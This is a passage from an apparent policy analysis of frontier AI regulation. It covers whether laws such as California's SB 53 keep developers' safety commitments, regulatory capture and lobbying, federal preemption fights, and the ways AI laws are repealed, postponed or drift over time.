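| Meta AI | Reached the EU in March 2025, nine months after Meta paused the launch | Data protection |

The Italian case is the most convincing. After the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, the company added an age check and a form for Europeans to object to training on their data. It probably would not have done both within a month without the order. The other delays are harder to interpret. Apple was arguing with the European Commission about competition law at the time, so it had a motive to blame regulation. It was also already releasing the features in stages by language.

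None of these delays concerned a catastrophic danger. Anthropic voluntarily decided in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview, and CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to. The US directive that blocked non-citizens' access to the model in June was an export control rather than an AI safety law.

### Preventing retreats

The best defence of laws like SB 53 is that they stop companies from abandoning good practices later, as the imaginary Posting Act did during a price war. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce. This defence depends on companies being likely to drop those practices otherwise, and there is good evidence that some do.

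Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, despite earlier promises to be open about the safety of major new models. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its voluntary framework to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. SB 53 would probably have prevented Google's delay, because it requires developers to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. But it lets developers weaken their frameworks openly, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's change.

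A dispute in February 2026 tested the law soon after it took effect. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour for models that were highly capable of hacking. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. On this reading, the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but if a company can decide what a promise means on the day it releases a model, the legal duty to keep that promise constrains it much less.

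In the same month, Anthropic dropped a central promise from its voluntary safety policy. It had pledged since 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, but now argued that pausing while less careful competitors carried on would not make the world safer. That may be right, and Anthropic explained the change publicly. When a company changes the framework it has published under SB 53, even to weaken it, the law requires only a public explanation.

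SB 53 seems to make it harder for developers to publish nothing, but it does little to keep their promises strong. OpenAI published system cards for all the models that the Midas Project complained about, and the dispute was over what the cards left out. A legislature could let companies strengthen their frameworks freely but require an agency's consent to weaken them. The agency would have to judge whether a change weakened a promise or updated an outdated one. Anthropic's experience with its own fixed lists suggests this would be difficult.

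### What a better study would compare

Most of this evidence is single cases from the first year or two of a law. Suppose SB 53 covers six large developers, and without the law each would have a 15% chance of weakening a major promise in a given year. The chance that none of them did so would still be 38% (0.85^6), so a year without weakened promises would be weak evidence that the law works.

Much of the research has also focused on the text of AI laws. CSIS compares what bills require, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* scores how strongly a policy emphasises goals such as safety or civil rights, without assessing whether it achieves them. Ziosi defends SB 53 as a first step, meant partly to generate evidence for later laws. That purpose makes measuring the law's effects more important, but confidential reports make them harder to measure.

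New York's hiring law offers the best opportunity for a proper comparison, because many large employers also hire outside the city and can use the same software there. Let N₀ and N₁ be the share of applications in New York that software screened before and after the law took effect, and let J₀ and J₁ be the same shares for those employers' jobs elsewhere. The law's effect is then roughly

E = (N₁ − N₀) − (J₁ − J₀).

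If the use of screening software rose from 40% to 45% in New York and from 40% to 60% elsewhere, the law kept use in New York about 15 percentage points lower than it would have been, assuming the two would otherwise have risen equally. Researchers could make the same comparison for the impact ratio, which matters more to applicants, but they would need employers' private records. The city would probably have to require employers to share them.

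Frontier developers can't be compared this way, because there are so few of them and most of the leading American ones fall under both California's law and the EU's. Researchers could still archive every version of each company's framework and ask experts to score how demanding it is, without telling them which company wrote it or when. They could include companies below SB 53's revenue threshold, to see whether the frameworks of covered companies weaken more slowly. The Illinois audits will allow a more direct check from 2028. If auditors find that developers regularly skip tests they promised to run, and the developers then start running them, the law will have changed what developers do as well as what they write.

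## Lobbying, elections and regulatory capture

Companies that must obey AI laws also help shape them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. People with opposite aims accuse AI developers of it. Some say that developers want rules that would burden their rivals, and others say that developers' lobbying has removed the useful parts of the rules.

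### Concentrated benefits and scattered costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rule that favours an industry gives each company a large gain and costs each member of the public very little. The companies therefore have good reason to study the rule, lobby for it and help friendly politicians, while most voters never hear of it. A politician who refuses the industry will face its opposition and gain few supporters in return.

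Suppose a rule earns three companies $100 million a year each and costs 100 million households $4 a year each. The households lose $400 million a year in total, which is $100 million more than the companies gain. A company that raised the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point would gain an average of $1 million a year, enough to hire a lobbyist, while a household that lowered it by the same amount would save an average of four cents a year.

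Stigler thought industries with political power usually preferred protection from new competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

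A critic in ProMarket objects that Stigler overstated his thesis by including the words "as a rule". In Stigler's own study of occupational licensing, more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant. Congress also deregulated the airlines in 1978, so an arrangement that suits an industry doesn't necessarily last.

Frontier AI partly fits the theory, because a few rich companies have a great deal at stake, but those companies also face organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens, and any of them might try to shape AI rules to its own advantage. A catastrophe also differs from a loss of $4 because voters may ignore a small chance of one for years and then react strongly to a near miss.

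### Dependence on the industry

A company can influence even officials who want no favours from it, because they need its knowledge. Dickinson points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying that expertise have their own interests. Governments also compete with these companies for staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that outside evaluators who sat beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of that pay would eventually apply to join them.

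Even the legislators behind the strongest state laws have asked the regulated companies to write some of the most important rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), sponsors from New York, Illinois and California asked developers to negotiate their own framework for slowing down. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and noted that the companies had the technical expertise. They didn't offer this as a substitute for legislation.

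Legal scholars use the term "information capture" for the advantage that companies gain by giving officials large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Businesses therefore don't seem to be overwhelming agencies with citations. However, the study excluded reports attached to the comments, where a company might put most of its material, and public comments don't show what happens in private meetings.

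### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting by companies, such as telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose a race with China, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten, and control of information, such as withholding details about training data, in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies liked to argue about technical details, where officials couldn't match them.

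These numbers reflect which methods experts had noticed, and the most noticed method may not be the one that changes the most laws. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought developers were not trying to do this because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That reason is now out of date, since, as Karpf notes, Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026.

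Lobbying spending has grown quickly. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each.

Much larger sums go to election campaigns. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future opposes strict state AI laws and announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such a threat can make other legislators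 cautious even if the target wins. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

### What counts as proof

Lobbying is evidence of influence, but influence can also produce good laws, for example when a company corrects a technical mistake. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

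- describe the public interest precisely enough that others could show the description to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry intended the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Evidence that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the federal commission that regulated railways. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted.

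They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies get rules or enforcement weakened, whereas Stigler worried mainly about companies using rules to keep competitors out.

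The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it, but they have doubts about that case too. Because hardly any case can meet the standard, it will clear some guilty companies, especially those that keep few records of what they wanted. It still helps identify which part of an accusation lacks evidence.

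Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a looser approach in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identifying 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. One of their most common categories covers violations and disputed interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. But breaking a law isn't regulatory capture unless the company also persuades officials to rewrite the law or ignore the violation. Birhane and colleagues state that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

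### Developers who ask for regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called the federal legislation that Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture". Amodei had outlined it in the second of his two essays on pacing. Karpf, who wants stricter enforcement of existing law, had already criticised the first essay, published in September. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

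Suppose the public interest is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe without needlessly excluding competitors. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is then a poor example of a shift away from that interest, because its revenue test exempts start-ups from most of its duties. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would add 1% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion on training. One of Wei's interviewees dismissed regulatory barriers for much the same reason.

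Other rules could favour large companies much more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), which summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's views, gives the examples of drug testing and the American banking reforms of 2010. Both aimed to protect the public, but established firms could afford the paperwork more easily, and many small banks left the market. A licensing system for AI, or a compute threshold with no exemption for small companies, might have a similar effect. The same $10 million of compliance would add 50% to the costs of a company that spends $20 million.

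There is also little evidence of intent. Anthropic publicly supports regulation, but Sacks has not shown that the company meant to shut out rivals. Sacks is himself a technology investor, and Wei and colleagues note that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though that could change as AI becomes more profitable.

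Karpf's criticism is stronger, because Anthropic could gain from rules modelled on its own practices. But the public might gain too, and a company that supports a good rule for selfish reasons has not captured the regulator. Karpf also says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Karpf is right, though, that evaluators who depend on a company's permission and money are a weak check on it.

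### Developers who oppose regulation

There is more evidence that companies have weakened AI laws, because anyone can compare successive drafts. One of Wei's interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act with a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher compute threshold. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. The final Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. EU governments also had a public-interest reason for the exemption, since researchers and small companies use these models.

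New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act after technology companies and investors lobbied against it. The changes also brought the act closer to California's law, and the governor had reason to want that alignment even without the lobbying. Companies' public statements don't reliably show what they lobby for, because companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, according to Wei and colleagues.

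The closest match between a request and a change came in 2024, when Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047. At its request, legislators soon removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices that had not yet caused harm. This meets most of the third requirement, but whether the change harmed the public is disputed. Anthropic thought liability after a disaster would make companies careful without forcing officials to prescribe safety methods too early. The same company can evidently ask for regulation and weaken it, so dividing developers into supporters and opponents is too simple.

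These cases are at most examples of weak capture. Each state law that passed still does more than no law would, and Stigler's remedy of deregulation would remove what remains.

### The dispute over preemption

Carpenter and Moss describe preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, as a favourite deregulatory tool of officials under President George W. Bush. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies ruled that states could not apply their mortgage laws to federally regulated lenders. AI developers have a legitimate argument for preemption, because they train one model for the whole country and could face fifty different sets of rules. The most important question is what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

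In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They gave up in December after opposition from state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, which calls the wider contest a "$150 million war".

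President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation, but a president can't repeal a state's laws. The order could still discourage states from passing new ones.

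On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. Another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, would simply have lost effect.

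In return, the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation under SB 53. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group ARI, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. If METR's recent trend continued, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold during the three years that states would have to wait. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry groups as well as from civil society and labour, so the draft was not a simple victory for developers.

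On 23 July, within seven weeks of the June draft, the sponsors moved toward their critics by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill would still have set uniform national standards, but it preempted less state law than the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in reactions collected by Capitol Releases.

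Congress as a whole moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would also override state laws. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and the bill would have let a company go to federal court if the government blocked its model.

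In November the FRONTIER Act's sponsors revised it again to keep stronger state laws in force. The change answered Carson's main objection, because federal law would become a minimum that states could exceed, but it gave up much of the uniformity that developers wanted. By early December neither this bill nor the SAFE AI Act, which existed only in outline, had become law.

### The November 2026 elections

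AI became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly, pro-safety groups had done well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

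This is some evidence that public opinion can outweigh money. It is also consistent with Stigler's theory, which predicts that politicians will respond more to voters when voters can inform themselves easily. People don't need to study legislation to notice a higher electricity bill or worry about a child who talks to a chatbot all night.

But Transformer did not think AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Campaign groups also choose whom to support, so their win records are weak evidence of the effect of their money. A group that backs ten candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning can expect nine victories without changing a single vote. Anthropic had helped to fund the pro-safety side, so the contest was not simply between voters and companies.

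The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 is probably better evidence, because it directly concerned AI law and senators rejected a measure that many technology companies favoured. Passing a new law is harder than blocking one. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business has the most influence over questions few voters follow. The elections gave Congress a reason to act on jobs, electricity prices and children's safety, which are not the main concerns of frontier AI laws. Few voters will follow how an agency defines a frontier developer or who pays its auditors, and companies will lobby on both.

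## Why laws weaken or disappear over time

At the end of 2024, the United States had a presidential order on AI safety, and Colorado had the country's first comprehensive state law on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Colorado repealed its law in May 2026, before it had applied to anyone. Even when legislators overcome lobbying and pass a good law, its effect may not last.

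A law can lose its force in five ways:

- A legislature repeals it, or a president revokes it if it is an executive order.
- Legislators postpone the date when its duties begin.
- The agency responsible for it doesn't get enough money to enforce it.
- Courts read its words more narrowly than before.
- The world changes while the text stays the same, which political scientists call policy drift.

Repeal and postponement attract attention because someone has to change the text. The others can happen with hardly any public debate.

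### Repeal

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, on his first day in office. His order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), also revoked 77 other orders and memoranda. It required officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate.

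An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. The party in the White House changed at five of the seven inaugurations from 2001 to 2025. But new presidents don't cancel everything. The national emergency that President Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015 remained in effect, although Biden's AI order had amended the order declaring it. The federal institute that tested AI models under Biden also survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

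Colorado's AI law should have been more durable because it was a statute. It would have required companies to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it in 2024, and soon set up a group to revise it. The legislature then delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

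In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued to block the law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes the court's order of 27 April as a temporary restraining order. The order also covered any replacement that legislators passed that session, so the lawsuit could delay the replacement as well.

Governor Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act on 14 May, 47 days before the original was due to start. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If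 the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

The new law passed with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so the repeal was not simply one party undoing the other's work. It may have corrected a mistake, but the original law never operated long enough for anyone to tell whether it reduced discrimination.

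### Postponement

The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before companies would have had to comply. Most of the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

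The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards companies needed and the national authorities that would supervise them. The late standards are a fair reason, because a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. But EU governments were responsible for setting up the authorities, so their lateness helped to justify the delay, and it could do so again in 2027. The delay also disappointed some critics of the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers its demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU bought time instead of fixing them.

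A postponement can have effects long after the new deadline. Under the regulation, a type of system lawfully on sale before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new copies as well as old ones, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Many companies will lose the exemption because they update their software often, but others may avoid major improvements in order to keep it.

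The regulation also weakened one duty that already applied. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Budgets and courts

A legislature that doesn't want to repeal a popular law can leave it unfunded. US taxpayers' legal duty to report their income didn't change between 2010 and 2018, but the tax authority's budget fell by 20% in real terms and the share of individual tax returns it examined fell by 46%, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

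A budget can also become inadequate without being cut. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives the example of regulators whose number of inspectors doesn't grow as fast as the activities they inspect. If the EU's AI Office kept its 36 evaluators while the number of models they supervised grew by 50% a year, after five years they would have 13% as much time for each model.

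Courts can narrow a law decades after it passed. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act of 1970 did not let the Environmental Protection Agency base emission limits on a general shift from coal to cleaner power, because Congress had not clearly authorised such a major step. An agency regulating AI under broadly worded powers could lose them in the same way.

Courts can also strike down parts of a law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech, because the court found that this requirement probably violated the companies' right to free speech. AI developers could make a similar argument against laws like SB 53, though they might well lose, since reporting on the risk of a biological attack is less political than defining hate speech.

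### Policy drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea of policy drift to explain why American social programmes seemed to protect people less than before, even though most had survived conservative attempts to cut them. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argues that the risks had changed while the programmes stayed much the same. Jobs had become less secure and more families had only one parent, but the programmes still reflected a time when the main danger was that a male breadwinner would lose his income.

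Drift can be accidental, but opponents of a law can also encourage it by blocking updates. Hacker's clearest example is a 1974 pensions law with a seemingly minor clause that exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was much easier than persuading it to pass something new. A federal law that displaced state AI laws could leave a similar gap if Congress failed to keep its own rules up to date.

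According to Hacker, drift is most likely when officials have little freedom to adapt a policy and legislators find it hard to replace. Galvin and Hacker add that automatic updating makes drift less likely. Frontier AI laws that contain fixed numbers are therefore exposed to drift. Compute thresholds can become outdated, and New York's fixed maximum fines will matter less to a company as its revenue grows. The EU's maximum fine for large companies, by contrast, rises with their turnover.

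Drift also creates pressure to repair the damage it causes. Galvin and Hacker examined four fields of American policy and found that the groups hurt by drift turned to other institutions when Congress was blocked, and that new groups formed to represent people the old ones had neglected. This process led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Even the successful reforms took decades, while frontier AI developers can train several generations of models in two or three years.

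### A simple model of survival

Suppose a law has the same chance, h, of losing its force in every year. The probability that it survives for t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly chance of losing force | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years | Even chance of survival at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 69 years |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% | 34 years |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 14 years |
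| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 years |

Small annual risks can make a law unlikely to last. If each of the five ways a law can lose force had an independent 2% chance of disabling it each year, the law would have a 13% chance of lasting 20 years.

The model treats the risk that a law is weakened or repealed as the same every year, but an executive order is fairly safe until the other party takes the presidency. In Colorado and the EU, the risk was greatest just before companies had to comply. The model also treats these failures as independent, but one president can revoke many orders at once. Trump revoked 78 actions in one day, so dividing AI policy among ten executive orders would add very little protection.

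Applying an average risk to a group of laws can greatly underestimate how many will survive if some are much safer than others. Suppose half of all AI laws have a 1% yearly chance of losing force and the other half have a 20% chance. The average is 10.5%, which suggests that 11% will survive for 20 years. The true figure is 41%, because about 82% of the safer laws survive and only 1% of the others do. So old laws that seem unusually secure may have been secure from the start, rather than becoming so with age.

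Finally, the model treats a law as either surviving or gone, so it can't represent laws that are partly kept or delayed. Colorado's replacement law keeps some protections, and the EU's postponed duties may still take effect.

### How long policies last in practice

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states have put to close referendums since 1900. Chance largely decides whether a very close vote succeeds, so the policies that narrowly passed should otherwise resemble those that narrowly failed. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in place. So were just under 40% of those that failed, because many had become law at a later attempt.

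If 80% of policies survive for 100 years, their average risk of ending is only about 0.2% a year. At 5% a year, fewer than 1% would last that long. Comparing passed policies with failed proposals is more useful, because it estimates what would have happened if the policies had not passed. Passing a policy raised its chance of being in place a century later by about 40 percentage points.

Supporters of a defeated proposal don't always win later. Gill and Lang (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, made a similar comparison of local votes to preserve land. Places where a proposal narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on average, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed. Counting the original vote, the places with a narrow victory still passed about 0.72 more proposals overall.

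AI laws may not last as long as these results suggest. Freitas-Groff's best explanation for persistence is that people lose interest in an issue after the vote and nobody reopens it. Policies that received more news coverage or affected more people were less persistent, and people are unlikely to lose interest in AI soon. Bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, much as SB 53 followed SB 1047 in California.

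The study also measures whether a policy is still in place, not whether it works, so a law that has lost most of its inspectors can still count. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the estimated effect larger, so obsolescence alone doesn't explain the result.

National constitutions have much shorter lives, although their drafters usually intend them to be permanent. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half last more than 19 years. If the risk of ending is constant, it is about 3.6% a year, and about 2.6% of constitutions would last a century. The Local reported in 2014 that only 14 of about 900, or 1.6%, had lasted that long, though many of the rest had been adopted less than a century earlier.

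Constitutions often fall with the governments that wrote them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) finds that wars and other crises make constitutions more likely to be replaced. AI laws in stable democracies don't face quite the same danger, but a serious AI accident or a military confrontation with China could make governments reconsider all of them at once. Their yearly risk of being weakened or repealed is probably well above that of a land or tax law that passed by referendum and was then forgotten, but two early failures are too few to estimate the difference.

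### Laws that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that some American reforms outlasted the coalitions behind them because they changed which groups had a stake in the policy. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, new airlines entered the market, old ones reorganised their routes, and Congress later abolished the board that had protected them. Hardly anyone was left who could restore the old system. The 1986 tax reform removed many special exemptions in return for lower rates, but the industries that wanted exemptions still existed, and Congress gradually gave them new ones.

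A law is also easier to repeal when its costs arrive before its benefits. In 1988 Congress expanded health insurance for older Americans and charged the better-off among them an extra tax before most of the benefits had begun. They protested, and Congress repealed the law the following year. Colorado's AI act had the same weakness. Companies could already estimate what it would cost them, but job applicants had not yet received any of the notices or explanations that might have led them to defend it.

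Hacker similarly argues that durable policies tend to involve organisations that are expensive to set up, to benefit groups that can defend themselves, and to make commitments that people plan their lives around. American pensioners have protected Social Security, while the poor families who relied on cash assistance could not prevent the 1996 cuts.

People don't know whether a frontier AI law will save them from a catastrophe, so they won't organise to defend it, but other groups might. The yearly audits in Illinois will create work for auditors, who will not want legislators to abolish the requirement. Developers that have already paid for safety teams may want to keep rules that make their rivals pay too. Legislators could strengthen these interests by starting the useful parts of a law early and phasing in the expensive ones.

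But the same interests would also defend a useless law. Auditors would have as much reason to oppose repealing a pointless audit requirement as a valuable one.

### Rigid and flexible laws

A law that is hard to change is likely to go out of date, but one that is easy to change is also easier for opponents to undo. How legislators should balance these risks depends on how fast the technology is advancing.

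As an invented example, suppose that each year a rigid law has a 1% chance of being repealed and a 10% chance of becoming useless because nobody can update it. A flexible law has a 5% chance of being repealed but only a 2% chance of becoming useless. After 20 years, the rigid law has a 10% chance of still working and the flexible one has a 24% chance. If the technology changed only a fifth as fast, the yearly chances of becoming useless would fall to 2% and 0.4%. The rigid law would then be the better choice, with a 55% chance of still working after 20 years, compared with 33% for the flexible one. AI resembles the fast case much more than the slow one.

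*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* finds that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, when they are more specific and when more groups take part in adopting them. The Local reported that Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution largely to how easy it is to change. Even so, a proposed amendment has to wait until after the next election. That delay would be sensible for abolishing an AI regulator, but far too long for updating a list of dangerous capabilities.

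**Sunset clauses.** A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This removes outdated laws, but also useful ones with weak support. A law that needed renewal every five years, with a 70% chance each time, would have a 24% chance of surviving four renewals. Congress let the federal assault weapons ban expire in 2004, but when 16 surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire, it made 14 of them permanent. The intelligence agencies were much better placed to lobby for renewal than the people the weapons ban was meant to protect.

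A sunset clause can also make a law stricter, as in Colorado's new AI law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. That requirement then expires unless legislators intervene. Other AI laws could similarly give small companies or untested products a temporary exemption, so that legislative inaction would favour the public.

**Mandatory reviews** require officials to reconsider a law, but the law stays in force if they do nothing. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and the EU cited this duty when it added "nudification" apps to the list in 2026. However, officials can complete a review and change nothing, and any proposal to amend a law gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. The regulation that added the nudification ban also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Reviews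 are still worth having for AI because they require few resources and make neglect easier to notice.

An independent agency can update technical details while fixed terms protect its leaders from political pressure. That protection works only if other institutions uphold it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, although the agency's founding statute lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. An independent agency also needs funding that a hostile legislature can't easily cut.

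California's privacy agency is better protected because voters created it in 2020 through a ballot measure, which guarantees it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The legislature can amend the measure by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. A similar measure for AI could let officials revise tests and thresholds freely but make the tests hard to abolish. Courts would have to decide which changes furthered the measure's purpose, and any serious mistake in it would remain until voters approved another measure.

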